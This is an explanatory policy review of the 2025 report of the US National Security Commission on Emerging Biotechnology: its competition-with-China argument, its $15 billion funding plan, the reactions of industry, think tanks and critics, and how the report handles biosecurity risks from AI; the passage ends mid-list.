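# Reception and criticism of the 2025 report of the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology

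## What did the commission say, and who responded?

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the legislative branch of the US government. Congress created it through the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2022, one of the annual laws that set policy for the US military. It studies emerging biotechnology, the newer methods for redesigning living things, or parts of them, to produce medicines, crops, fuels or materials. On 8 April 2025 the commission delivered its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, to Congress. The commissioners warned that China was overtaking the United States in the field, and they asked for at least $15 billion in federal funding over five years. Industry bodies, policy analysts, reporters and at least one hostile columnist responded within days, and some of the report's most visible defenders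 in that period were its own authors.

### The commission and its method

U.S. Congress' *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2023), the founding provision as carried on the commission's website, provides for 12 members. The senior Republican and Democrat on each chamber's armed services committee each chose a sitting member of Congress and an outside expert, and the party leaders in the House and Senate chose the other four members. Lawmakers tied the commission's purpose to the work of the Department of Defense but asked it to consider a much wider range of matters, from global competitiveness to ethics and data privacy. The commissioners interpreted their task broadly and counted economic resilience, health, food and energy as parts of national security, so they also made recommendations about green cards and high-school science.

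The commission had eleven members when it reported. Four are members of Congress, two from each party: Senators Todd Young (the Republican chair) and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna. NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists the other seven as Michelle Rozo (the vice chair), Paul Arcangeli, Angela Belcher, Dawn Meyerriecks, Eric Schmidt, Alexander Titus and Dov Zakheim. Schmidt used to run Google, and Arcangeli was staff director of the House Armed Services Committee. Rozo worked on biotechnology policy at the National Security Council and is now a vice president at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that supports the US national security community.

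The twelfth seat had belonged to Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of the synthetic biology company Ginkgo Bioworks and the commission's first chair, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections*. Young replaced him in September 2024, and Kelly returned to Ginkgo full time, according to the commission's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024). A biotechnology executive therefore led the commission for about eighteen months of its research for a report that asks for public investment in biotechnology companies. Kelly had left the commission by the time the remaining eleven members unanimously approved the text.

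NSCEB says it conducted its research from April 2023 to February 2025. Commissioners and staff met more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries, visited laboratories, factories, farms and military bases, and reviewed classified and unclassified material. Only readers with a security clearance and a need to know can see the separate classified annex, so outside critics can assess the public argument but not all the material behind it.

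The statute allows the commission to operate for 18 months after its final report, and the commissioners said they would spend that time helping to get their recommendations into law. That period would have ended in October 2026, but the commission's September newsletter (NSCEB, 2026) gave 31 December 2026 as the date its authority expires. The commission was still adding to its case that autumn, with a paper announced on 15 October that Bergeson (2026) describes in *NSCEB Publishes Paper on How Biotechnology Can Secure America's Fertilizer Supply*.

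### The argument of the report

The commissioners base their argument on the claim that biology is turning from a field of discovery into one of design, as chemistry did in the 1880s and physics in the 1940s, and that artificial intelligence is driving the change. Their main example is AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and most medicines work by fitting that shape as a key fits a lock. For decades, laboratories worked out protein shapes one at a time and deposited the results in a public collection, the Protein Data Bank. AlphaFold's developers trained it on such data, and it now predicts most structures to within the width of an atom. Scientists have used it on hundreds of millions of proteins.

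The commissioners extrapolate a long way from AlphaFold. They expect researchers to program cells much as people program computers, without having to know exactly how a given cell works. They concede that biology is not yet fully engineerable, and propose a large research programme to make it so. AlphaFold also explains their interest in data. It would have had little to train on without the carefully kept Protein Data Bank, and they conclude that a country without good biological data will fall behind in AI-driven biology.

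The commissioners argue that China's government has treated biotechnology as a strategic priority for twenty years. They expect a pattern seen in other industries: Chinese firms acquire foreign know-how, state support helps them produce at a scale competitors cannot match, and Beijing gains leverage over everyone who depends on them. Their usual example is WuXi AppTec, a Chinese contract manufacturer that makes ingredients for widely used medicines.

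The commission became more alarmed between its interim and final reports, as McKenzie (2025) noted in *Federal Commission Calls for Multibillion-dollar Biotech Funding Boost*. The interim report of December 2023 still placed the United States ahead. The final report is not entirely consistent on this point. Its opening letter says the country is falling behind "in key areas", while its chapter on national priorities says the country "enjoys the global lead" for now. Both can be true if America leads overall but has fallen behind in particular fields, but that is a milder position than the executive summary's, which presents a choice between acting and accepting defeat.

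The commissioners want action within three years because they expect a sudden leap in biotechnology, comparable to the arrival of ChatGPT, and believe that whoever gets there first will be impossible to catch. The executive summary gives no calculation for the three-year figure. NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026), a review of the following year, repeats the warning and adds that China is moving faster than the commission had expected.

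The commission recommends a two-track approach: "make America innovate faster, and slow China down." The first track consists of research money, simpler regulation and government commitments to buy new products, and the second of limits on investment, exports and the use of Chinese suppliers. The commissioners insist that the tracks belong together, since a small American company may have to choose between doing business with China and going out of business, and a restriction that takes away its Chinese partner without opening another market could force it to close. They want narrow export controls, because the supply chains are spread across the world, but are more willing to restrict investment broadly. They also allow for work with China, "where prudent", on international safety standards.

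They sort their recommendations into six groups, which they call pillars.

| Pillar | Number of recommendations | One example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make biotechnology a national priority | 3 | A National Biotechnology Coordination Office in the White House, to coordinate federal policy |
| 2. Help private companies reach full-scale production | 13 | A ban on certain Chinese suppliers for companies that work with national security agencies or the health department |
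| 3. Use biotechnology for defence | 10 | Principles for the ethical use of biotechnology by the military |
| 4. Out-innovate strategic competitors | 9 | A Web of Biological Data, a single point of access to high-quality data for researchers |
| 5. Build the workforce | 7 | New green cards for foreign biotechnology specialists |
| 6. Work with allies | 7 | Pooled purchasing of biotechnology products among NATO countries |

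The report's funding table lists 49 recommendations. Some sources give the number as 50, and one Federation of American Scientists page uses both figures. The commissioners mark their 18 top priorities by writing that Congress "must" act, and use "should" for the other 31. The supplier ban in the second pillar revives the idea of the BIOSECURE Act, a bill to keep federal money from companies that use certain Chinese biotechnology suppliers. The House passed the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate, according to McKenzie.

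### Terms from the safety debate

Dual-use research can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. If plant scientists learn how a fungus gets past the defences of wheat, breeders can use the finding to grow resistant wheat, but a hostile state could use it to plan an attack on the harvest. The commissioners ask readers to imagine catastrophes that include a crop disease aimed at American farms. US officials reserve the narrower term "dual-use research of concern" for work that someone could turn to serious harm with little or no modification.

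A biological design tool is an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design molecules such as proteins or DNA sequences. The best known, AlphaFold, is a prediction tool. Others design new proteins, such as one that would bind to a virus and disable it. The worry is that a tool that can design a useful molecule might also design a toxic one, which makes these tools dual-use. Policy writers often call the use of AI in biology, and the questions it raises, AIxBio.

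Gene synthesis screening applies when a customer sends a DNA sequence as a file to a specialist company that makes DNA to order. A company that screens compares the sequence with those of known hazards and checks who the customer is. If part of an order matches a dangerous virus and the buyer has no connection to any laboratory, the company should hold the order and investigate. NSCEB notes that the American standards for screening were voluntary as of February 2025. The commissioners want the government to enforce them as part of a broader proposal on safety.

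### The first responses

Commissioners were the first to speak for the report. Young presented it to the House Armed Services Committee on the day it came out, and his office circulated the launch announcement, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Urges Swift Action*. A day later, the four commissioners who sit in Congress introduced the National Biotechnology Initiative Act, a bill to set up the coordination office. The press then went to the same people for comment. Young and Arcangeli are the two voices in favour in Axios' *U.S. trails China in race to utilize biotech on the battlefield*, balanced by a short "reality check" about thin industrial capacity and the cost of getting from laboratory to market. The commissioners were promoting their own report, so their support is not outside confirmation of its claims, though it doesn't count against them either.

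The first outside endorsement came from the industry. On publication day, John Crowley, president of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), called the report a roadmap in a press statement (BIO, 2025). BIO is the trade association of the companies that stand to gain from the proposed investment and lighter regulation. Crowley's warning was stronger than the commissioners'. They had written that without action within three years the country would "risk falling behind"; he wrote that it "will cede its dominance" to China in the next few years. The commissioners also cite a BIO survey in which 79 percent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese manufacturers for at least part of their production, though they credit it to an industry group in the main text and name BIO only in the endnote. That June, Crowley hosted Rozo and a fellow commissioner at BIO's convention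 (Bio.News, *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security*, 2025).

The Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025) followed on 10 April. The federation is a policy organisation with nothing to sell, so its support carries more weight than a trade body's, but it did have links to the project. In an appendix, the commissioners cite its 2023 proposal for a research challenge in biomanufacturing, and the federation later helped NSCEB stage a symposium in Washington. Its statement is warm and general. One staff member, Nazish Jeffery, said that the recommendations would need refining and adding to. Another, Yong-Bee Lim, spoke of realising the promise of biotechnology "while reducing the risks of misuse", the only reference to misuse in either endorsement.

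Much of the early writing was neutral. Fierce Biotech's *Congressional commission urges $15B, more action to maintain US biotech advantage* and McKenzie's article for the American Institute of Physics are news reports, and the National Law Review (2025) ran a summary for lawyers. The most careful neutral account is the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), dated 17 April. Todd Kuiken, an analyst at the service, which is part of Congress's nonpartisan staff, sets out the recommendations, matches some of them to pending bills and leaves members to decide whether any action is warranted. He comes closest to criticism in the last sentence, where he suggests that Congress could also consider competitiveness in a context broader than the Defense Department and China.

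*Understanding the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Report*, by Julie Heng of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is also mostly summary. In places Heng gives her own view, telling policymakers that they "must understand" that a biotechnology revolution is close and that strengthening the American industry is crucial. She does not test the commission's figures, and she states the 79 percent from BIO's survey as fact about American pharmaceutical companies, without mentioning the survey or who ran it.

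Criticism was scarcer, and the more substantial piece came from the trade press. In *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), published on 17 April, the industry news service BioCentury objected that the commissioners portray China as malevolent and therefore treat biotechnology as a zero-sum game, in which any Chinese gain is an American loss. It interpreted the report as a call to cut business and academic ties between the two countries' life sciences. That goes somewhat beyond the text, which proposes narrow export controls and provides for joint work on safety, but it describes the tone fairly. BioCentury also pointed out that the Trump administration had frozen research grants and shed staff at the health agencies since the commission finished its report, which it dated to 2024. It appears to be wrong about the date, since the commissioners say their research ended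 in February 2025 and some of their endnotes cite web pages consulted in March, but the cuts fit awkwardly with the report either way.

The openly hostile response was an opinion piece of 16 April in The New American, a right-wing American magazine linked to the John Birch Society. Kyrylenko (2025), in *Congressional Panel Charts Path to Biosecurity State*, attacks the commission's members as much as its programme. She sees the commission as a vehicle for intelligence and defence insiders who have spent decades eroding personal freedom, and she would rather the country returned to limited government and normalised its foreign relations, so that it had no biotechnology race to run. The insider backgrounds are real, and the commission advertises them, but four of the eleven members hold elected office and so do not belong to the "unelected class" she describes. She also warns of Wuhan-style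 laboratories near American cities, but the commissioners propose six research centres within the existing national laboratories. These errors do not undermine her objection to the race itself, and BioCentury, which writes for the industry the report aims to help, had doubts about the same premise.

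## Was the investment plan well received, and is $15 billion the right sum?

The plan's supporters agreed with the commission that the United States is good at biological discovery but poor at turning discoveries into products. In BIO's statement, Crowley valued the report as a way to unlock private investment. Staff at the Federation of American Scientists listed the problems they hoped it would solve: federal agencies with no common strategy, companies that struggle to move from the laboratory to large-scale production, and too few trained workers. Jeffery expected public money to lower the risk for private investors, who would then put in their own. Neither she nor Crowley mentioned the $15 billion.

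BIO represents companies that would benefit from the plan, whereas the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is interested in the policy. In *The Emerging Reach of the Bioeconomy* (2025), FAS staff promised both to analyse the report and to advocate for it, and described their own record of influence in the field. Their praise is some evidence for the plan, since it shows that the plan matches what specialists already wanted, but they were also campaigning for it. At CSIS, Heng supported a stronger industry in general rather than particular budget lines.

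In 2026, Google DeepMind and its sister drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, endorsed five bills that reflect the recommendations, according to NSCEB's August newsletter. Four would have the government collect, standardise or share biological data. As the makers of AlphaFold, the companies know better than most how valuable a public data collection is, and they would be among the heaviest users of a new one.

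### What the money would buy

In an appendix, NSCEB gives a cost for every recommendation. The 49 line items add up to $15.142 billion over five years, or about $3 billion a year, and eight of them make up three-quarters of the total.

| Item | Five-year cost | Share | Congress "must" or "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research programme to make biology predictably engineerable | $5 billion | 33% | Should |
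| Centers for Biotechnology at the national laboratories | $1.2 billion | 8% | Must |
| Independence Investment Fund | $1.065 billion | 7% | Must |
| Safe, secure and responsible research | $1.04 billion | 7% | Must |
| Standards to make biological data usable by AI | $890 million | 6% | Should |
| Pilot factories for industrial products | $800 million | 5% | Must |
| Commercial factories for military needs | $762 million | 5% | Must |
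| Web of Biological Data | $700 million | 5% | Must |
| The other 41 recommendations | $3.685 billion | 24% | Both |

Most of the money would go to research. The fourth pillar, on out-innovating competitors, receives $9.755 billion, or 64 percent, while the second, on helping companies reach full-scale production, receives $2.64 billion. This seems at odds with the commissioners' own view that the United States already innovates better than any other country but struggles to commercialise the results. One answer is that better science would make production easier. Biologists often cannot predict how a redesigned microbe will behave until they grow it, so companies pay for repeated trial and error. The $5 billion programme aims to replace much of that with calculation. Another answer is that the commissioners also count simpler regulation as help for companies, and it costs the government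 little.

The pilot factories are for a later stage. A microbe that makes a useful chemical in a flask may fail in a 75,000-litre tank, and investors want to see it work in the tank before they commit money. The commissioners put the cost of a precommercial facility at $100 million to $200 million, so $800 million would pay for four to eight, or fewer after the Department of Energy upgrades the two it already runs. Their model is a plant in Ghent, Belgium. The European Union and the local government helped pay to build it, and user fees now cover most of its running costs. The commissioners would build more American plants only if companies wanted to use them.

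### The investment fund

The Independence Investment Fund would make the government an investor in young companies. Congress would give the Department of Commerce about $1 billion to start it. The department would set broad priorities and could suggest companies, but professional managers outside government would make the final decisions, with advice from venture capitalists, other large investors and a representative of the coordination office. The commissioners expect private investors to follow the fund because they would see its early stake in a company as a sign that a market exists. Profits would pay for later investments, though the fund might need a second, smaller sum from Congress after about ten years.

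Several federal investment schemes already exist, including In-Q-Tel, where Rozo works. The commissioners argue for another because none of these is tasked with creating a competitor to WuXi AppTec, the Chinese manufacturer. The new fund seems unlikely to create one either. The commissioners would reserve roughly 30 percent of it, or about $320 million, for biotechnology, and by their own figures a single late-stage funding round for a biotechnology company takes between $30 million and $200 million. WuXi AppTec had 38,000 employees and revenue of almost $6 billion in 2023. The other $745 million could go to unrelated security technologies, although it counts towards the biotechnology total. Rozo told BioCentury that the commission saw no need to limit the fund to biotechnology.

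The commissioners say they want to support competition without picking winners, but an investment fund has to choose which companies to back. Outside managers make it harder for a politician to steer money to a firm in her own state, but they don't change who bears the loss when a company fails.

### Testing the sum

The commissioners warn that any smaller amount "risks hamstringing U.S. innovation and product development." Young told reporters that the sum was the bare minimum and that the commission had left out second- and third-order priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Congressional biotech commission calls for $15B over 5 years*. But by the commission's own ranking, lawmakers could fund every top priority for well under half the money. In its funding table, the 18 recommendations on which Congress "must" act cost $6.324 billion together. The remaining $8.818 billion, 58 percent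 of the total, is for things Congress "should" do, including the $5 billion research programme.

The $15 billion is the sum of the individual line items, and the arithmetic behind some of the smaller programmes is easy to follow. One education scheme, for instance, consists of 30 grants a year of $300,000, followed by 15 grants of $2 million. But the total doesn't show that the country needs to spend this much to stay ahead of China, as Young and the executive summary claim. To support that claim, one would need some estimate of what the United States would lose by spending $10 billion, or gain by spending $20 billion.

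Sixteen of the 49 lines are costed at $0. For some of these, such as naming a senior official for biotechnology in each agency, that is roughly accurate. Others shift the cost elsewhere. A ban on Chinese suppliers, for example, costs the Treasury little but forces companies to find new ones, which the commissioners accept may be more expensive.

The most misleading zero is for a tax change. Companies could once deduct all their domestic research spending from taxable income in the year they spent it, until a change in the law made them spread the deduction over five years. The commissioners want to restore the immediate deduction. The Treasury would then collect less tax in the early years and recover part of the loss later, because a company that deducts all of a year's spending at once has none of it left to deduct in the following years. The zero makes sense only if the table leaves out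 lost revenue. Because the deduction is open to every industry, the early losses could easily exceed the other 48 lines combined.

The proposed $3 billion a year is modest compared with existing federal spending. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research, has a budget of more than $45 billion a year, about fifteen times as much. The commission says the government's two grant programmes for innovative small businesses distribute over $3 billion a year across all technologies. There seems to be no reliable figure for total federal biotechnology spending. NSCEB reported that House appropriators told the White House budget office in July 2026 to produce one. Without it, Congress cannot easily tell how much of the plan would duplicate work that agencies already fund.

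$15 billion is a fair price for the programmes on the list. The commissioners' stronger claim, that anything less would do harm, is poorly supported.

### Subsidy and its risks

The commissioners argue that taxpayers should help build factories because some technologies matter to national security but are too risky for private investors alone. Young told Breaking Defense that the country could "either pay now or pay a lot more later". He pointed to the CHIPS Act of 2022, in which Congress set aside roughly $50 billion to bring semiconductor production back after much of it had gone abroad. In biotechnology, he argued, there are still American companies to support. Breaking Defense also listed President Trump's criticism of the CHIPS Act, along with budget deficits, among the obstacles to the plan.

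The commissioners themselves warn about subsidies, repeating the complaint that the small-business programmes, the larger of which is Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR), have produced "SBIR mills". These are firms that live on one early-stage grant after another and never sell a product. The commissioners would still give the programmes a bigger share of agency research budgets, with reforms to favour companies likely to reach the market. The pilot factories have a better safeguard because they depend on user fees, which soon show whether anyone needs them.

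### Exempting familiar products

In *Simplify Regulation for American Biotechnology Companies*, the NSCEB report's section on regulation, the commissioners argue that agencies waste effort on products they already understand. They would treat a product as familiar if it is generally understood to be safe and could have been made by conventional means, or if it closely resembles one regulators have already reviewed. American regulators have approved apples and potatoes that do not turn brown when cut, but a pear with the same trait would probably still go through the whole process because agencies lack the legal authority to rely on the earlier decisions. The commissioners want Congress to act because a federal court in 2024 struck down a 2020 Department of Agriculture rule that tried to create exemptions.

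They also have a practical argument, which is that regulators who spent less time reviewing pears would have more time for products unlike anything in nature. The agriculture department's plant and animal health service received an average of 4.5 requests for review a year from 1992 to 2022, and 43 in 2023. Experts told the commission that nine people at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handle food safety for plants and microbes made with biotechnology.

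The weak point is the word "familiar", because a gene that does no harm in an orchard tree might matter more in a plant that crosses with wild relatives. The commissioners acknowledge that some living products multiply in the environment and may need a closer look. They also write that regulators need scientific information to justify simpler pathways, but that the agriculture department's grants for such research come to only $5 million to $6 million a year and do not support trials over several seasons and locations. They propose a new research programme and a National Academies study of safety to fill these gaps in the evidence. A cautious legislator might want those results before writing the exemptions. The best reply is that the 2025 text would authorise regulators to relax the rules based on accumulated evidence, so experts would still judge each category.

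The commission's later work would leave regulators less discretion. *The Future of Biotechnology Regulation*, a series that began in January 2026, opens with 30 policy options. Agencies would sort products into tiers, exempting or fast-tracking familiar ones and scrutinizing novel ones most closely. Congress would require agencies, where the law allows, to extend old decisions to "substantially similar" products. It would also encourage them to weigh benefits against risks and tell them to use conditional approvals. These let a company sell a product in limited circumstances while it gathers more data.

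The paper's main example, engineered mosquitoes whose female offspring do not survive to bite, supports only part of this. US approval has been pending for 15 years, partly because responsibility passed from the agriculture department to the FDA and then to the Environmental Protection Agency. Brazil approved the mosquitoes in nine years. The US delay is a good argument for deciding at the outset which agency is in charge, but it has little bearing on exemptions, since the commission would keep the strictest review for novel products like these mosquitoes.

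### The research cuts of 2025

BioCentury's complaint about timing is a stronger objection to the $15 billion than any argument against subsidies. The Trump administration froze billions of dollars in biomedical grants to elite universities, cut deeply into the NIH's own laboratories, and pushed a quarter of the FDA's staff out of government. The commissioners meant their plan to add to the existing research system. If that system shrinks by $3 billion a year, the plan would only offset the loss, and the money would go to different places, since none of the plan's 49 lines mentions the NIH.

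The cuts also change the case for simpler regulation. The commissioners wanted exemptions and more staff together, and set aside $270 million to prepare agencies for novel products. With far fewer staff, an agency might exempt products because nobody is free to review them, regardless of the evidence on safety. It would be unfair to blame the commissioners for not foreseeing all this, but they calculated the $15 billion before the cuts, so it can hardly still be the minimum the country needs.

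### What Congress has done

The coordination office, the first item on the commission's list, does not exist yet. McKenzie reports that the National Biotechnology Initiative Act would give it $132 million over five years. This is the sum of the table's $32 million for the office and $100 million for simpler regulation, which the office would lead. According to the bill tracker The Lobby's *National Biotechnology Initiative Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate committee held a hearing on 19 March 2026, but neither chamber had passed the bill by that April.

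Bice also submitted it as an amendment to the defence authorization bill for fiscal year 2027. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists it with twelve others, including one for the pilot biopharmaceutical centre, two for pilot factories and one for the investment fund, which the sponsors have moved from Commerce to the Treasury. The list does not include the two largest items in the funding table, the $5 billion research programme and the national laboratory centres.

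Defence authorization acts have carried more of the programme into law. The act for fiscal year 2026 was a response to the report. Breaking Defense's *Biotech boosters win big in both HASC, SASC defense policy bills* (2025) found many of the final recommendations in the committee drafts, including a Pentagon-wide biotechnology strategy and a Biotechnology Management Office to write it. Trump signed the final act, which included the BIOSECURE Act, on 18 December 2025, according to Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions and New Opportunities* (2025). The fiscal year 2025 act also contained proposals from the commission, but NSCEB's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Announces FY25 NDAA Biotechnology Provisions* (2024) shows that they dated from May 2024, before the report.

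The next act has met opposition unrelated to biotechnology. Lee (2026) reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version in protest at the war in Iran, and that the House passed its own a week later, on 22 July 2026, by 216 votes to 212. In mid-October Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, were still comparing the House's bill with a Senate committee draft. NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026) describes the draft's biotechnology provisions, most of which call for reviews, briefings and reports. One assigns work to the Biotechnology Management Office.

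The commission counted 21 provisions based on its recommendations that had become law by 1 January 2026, and 26 by 1 August. The count includes provisions that reflect a recommendation only in part, and it does not measure funding. Authorization acts set policy, and Congress provides most of the funds through separate appropriations. Two of the economic proposals have nevertheless gone ahead in substance. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research in the tax law of July 2025, and the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for a network of cloud laboratories, which scientists can run remotely. The commission had asked for $80 million for the network. Bills that would together require at least five pilot factories were still pending in the House in August 2026.

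## Did the report take the dual-use risks of AI seriously enough?

The commissioners set aside $1.04 billion for safe, secure and responsible research. A year before the report, four biosecurity organisations had given them detailed recommendations for such a programme. The commissioners adopted the recommendation on gene synthesis screening, but their section on safety contains very little about AI models.

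### What biosecurity groups asked for in 2024

In January 2024, a month after its interim report, the commission published a paper of policy options for AIxBio. That April, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, FAS, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University answered both documents in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024). They praised the commission's work and asked it to put two classes of pandemic risk first: AI that makes it easier to bring back a dangerous virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories and collections, and AI that helps someone create a new or enhanced biological agent capable of starting a pandemic. They kept the focus narrow so that most AI work in biology could continue unobstructed.

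Their most demanding request was that developers of highly capable models be required to test them for pandemic-level risks before release. The tests would include red teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help out of a model. A federal agency would audit the models and tell Congress what powers it needed to act on a bad result. They noted that it was unclear whether any agency had the authority to do either.

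They also wanted Congress to make every supplier of synthetic DNA screen its orders and customers. Screening applies only when someone is about to turn a computer design into physical material, so the groups also wanted earlier safeguards. They asked for controlled access to new data that could raise pandemic risk, such as data on how easily a pathogen spreads or evades immunity. Academic scientists often publish biological design tools in full for anyone to copy, and the groups asked developers and funders to reconsider this for the riskiest tools.

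The commission had proposed a national network of remotely run cloud laboratories. The groups agreed, on the condition that strict rules came before the network or at least alongside it. A cloud laboratory reduces the skill a user needs, and its staff have few ways to check what a mailed sample really contains. The groups wanted operators to verify samples, confirm users' identities and log every experiment.

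Hopkins and colleagues disagreed with the commission's whole approach to competition. They thought its suggested study comparing American AIxBio capabilities with those of rival countries would be useful, but did not want competition to be the main influence on how strict the rules should be.

### What the commissioners proposed

Section 4.4 of the report, *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, describes a safety system that is both burdensome and full of gaps. Several agencies inspect the same laboratory and ask the same questions on different schedules. The health department, the FBI and the White House share responsibility for gene synthesis policy, and many of the agencies see safety as peripheral to their work. The government took 13 years to update its guidance on screening and ten years to modernise its rules on dual-use research of concern.

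The commissioners also think the government's tools are crude. Lists of dangerous organisms work when experts already know how much risk each one poses, but they work much less well for anything new. Officials don't routinely measure whether their rules work, so nobody knows how much the rules improve safety or hold back innovation.

The other crude tool is the moratorium, which the commissioners describe as a stop-work order on innovation. They argue that unexpected pauses make researchers lose time, money and public trust, and that the country cannot risk them while China advances. Their examples don't support this very well. In the early days of genetic engineering, scientists paused some of their own work and spent years designing safety rules with the government. Yet the commissioners say America has led in biotechnology since the 1970s, so the pause evidently did no lasting harm. Their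 second example is the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments, but no pause followed.

They would prefer a single body with five duties:

1. Find emerging risks, by testing equipment and advanced tools and by collecting reports from industry, academia and whistleblowers.
2. Fund research on safety, including machine-learning methods for judging how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is.
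3. Develop good practice and encourage laboratories to adopt it.
4. Take over regulation, beginning with dangerous pathogens and gene synthesis screening, and license high-containment laboratories.
5. Work with other countries on standards and the prevention of misuse.

The recommendation is worded less strongly than some supporters suggest. The report says Congress "must" direct the executive branch to advance safe research, but it calls the new body only "one solution" and the Department of Commerce the "logical place" for it. Lawmakers could follow the recommendation fully without creating the body.

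### Comparing request and result

| Request in 2024 | Response in section 4.4 |
|---|---|
| Put two classes of pandemic risk first | No ranking of risks |
| Compulsory tests of highly capable AI models before release | No such rule, though the new body would test "advanced tools" |
| Compulsory gene synthesis screening | Largely granted: the new body would enforce screening |
| Safeguards for cloud laboratories | None specified |
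| Controlled access to hazardous biological data | None specified; the body would advise on cybersecurity for biological data |
| Limits on access to the riskiest biological design tools | None specified |
| An expert group to assess the risks of AI models | A permanent body to assess risks from biotechnology in general |
| International norms | Granted in general terms |

The report's clearest success is on screening. The commissioners complain that the existing rules are voluntary and limited to federal research, and they want the new body to start enforcing screening immediately. They do not explicitly say that every supplier and private customer would have to comply, but their complaint makes little sense otherwise.

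AI appears in section 4.4 mostly as a comparison or an aid. The commissioners mention AI-powered protein design as one of several reasons to update the rules, and they want machine learning to help assess new sequences. They discuss ChatGPT at greater length, but as an example of a government reacting too slowly. They do not distinguish between chatbots that give novices expert advice and biological design tools that give experts new molecules, which call for different safeguards.

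Other parts of the report narrow the gap slightly. In the appendices that begin with NSCEB's *Technical Glossary* (2025), the commissioners propose a $640 million standards hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Among many other tasks, the hub would develop biosafety and biosecurity standards, as well as cybersecurity frameworks for biological data. Another recommendation would keep bulk and sensitive biological data away from China, whereas the 2024 groups were worried about what anyone at all could do with the most hazardous data.

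The lack of rules for cloud laboratories matters more now that the National Science Foundation has announced funding for a network of them. The groups had wanted the safeguards settled first.

These omissions are unlikely to be due to ignorance, because the commission's AIxBio paper of January 2024 had suggested independent risk assessments for AI models and standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms. Section 4.4 of the 2025 report contains neither proposal in that form.

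### Safety in the service of innovation

The commissioners nearly always justify safety by what it does for industry. They open Section 4.4 with American innovators doing "what they do best" and end its argument by claiming that better oversight will give those innovators the confidence to "out-innovate the world". Hopkins and colleagues had warned against letting competition set the level of oversight, and competition at least shapes how the commissioners argue for oversight here.

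In the commission's defence, the two aims often coincide. A DNA company that screens carefully loses business to one that doesn't, so a rule that binds both companies protects the responsible one as well as the public. Hopkins and colleagues themselves wrote that good policy should leave room for a strong biotechnology industry. The commissioners also allotted substantial money to safety. In *Congress Must Act to Secure U.S. Biotechnology*, written in direct response to the report after a Capitol Hill event in September 2025, Nuclear Threat Initiative staff asked for at least 1 to 2 percent of federal biotechnology investment to go to biosafety and biosecurity. They calculated this as $150 million to $300 million of the commission's $15 billion. The commissioners had already set aside more than three times the higher figure, though their money would presumably have to pay for a regulator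 as well as research.

Safety and innovation can conflict. Suppose a laboratory has built a useful model that could also help someone enhance a virus. Withholding it would slow honest researchers, and publishing it would increase the danger. The commissioners say that policy should reduce risks "while maximizing benefit", which does not help in choosing between the two. The 2024 groups had at least proposed identifying the pandemic-level risks first and then deciding which of them are unacceptable whatever the benefit.

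### A regulator inside the Commerce Department

The commissioners chose the Department of Commerce partly for its "culture of promoting innovation and economic development." Some of the specialists they drew on would count that culture against it. An endnote to the proposal cites *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority to Safeguard U.S. Leadership* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025), a Scowcroft Institute paper published three months before the report. The paper calls for an agency that answers directly to the president and is separate from any department that funds, conducts or promotes life sciences research. It describes independent oversight as already best practice in air travel, finance and nuclear power.

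Under the original plan, the Commerce Department would have had a conflict of interest. It would have launched the Independence Investment Fund, which would have given it a stake in the success of young biotechnology companies, while enforcing safety rules against them. The new body would also both fund safety research and regulate the laboratories that might apply for the money. Snyder and colleagues propose keeping technical assistance and policy research in a separate office from enforcement, so that laboratories could ask for help without risking punishment.

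There is still a reasonable case for Commerce. The conflict of interest that most concerns Snyder and colleagues arises when agencies oversee research they fund, and Commerce is not the main funder of work on pathogens. It already has measurement experts at NIST, and its Bureau of Industry and Security enforces export controls that companies often dislike. Congress might also approve a new office in an existing department more readily than a new agency. NTI accepted the compromise, endorsing both the proposed entity and the commission's approach to governance.

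On balance, the independent model is better for a body that has to make unpopular decisions, but the commissioners could have removed much of the problem without it. They could have kept the investment fund out of the same department, as the later amendment would, or given the regulator's head a fixed term and a duty to report directly to Congress, but Section 4.4 includes no such protection.

### Can a general body deal with AI?

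The commissioners' best answer to the complaint about AI is that detailed rules go out of date. A law written around the models of early 2025 might have become outdated, as the old lists of pathogens did, while a permanent body with broad powers could respond to later developments.

Sam Weiss Evans makes this case most fully in the Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (June 2026). He is not a neutral judge, having represented the commission at the NTI event nine months earlier. He argues that American biosecurity follows a cycle of "whoops then fix", in which officials wait for something to go wrong and then give the job to whichever agency is most convenient. Each agency then notices only the problems its own tools can solve. For example, the NIH's safety guidelines apply to institutions that receive federal money, so a privately funded laboratory can fall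 outside them, and export control officials have no way to deal with a danger that never crosses a border.

Evans sets out seven requirements for any replacement. It would have to:

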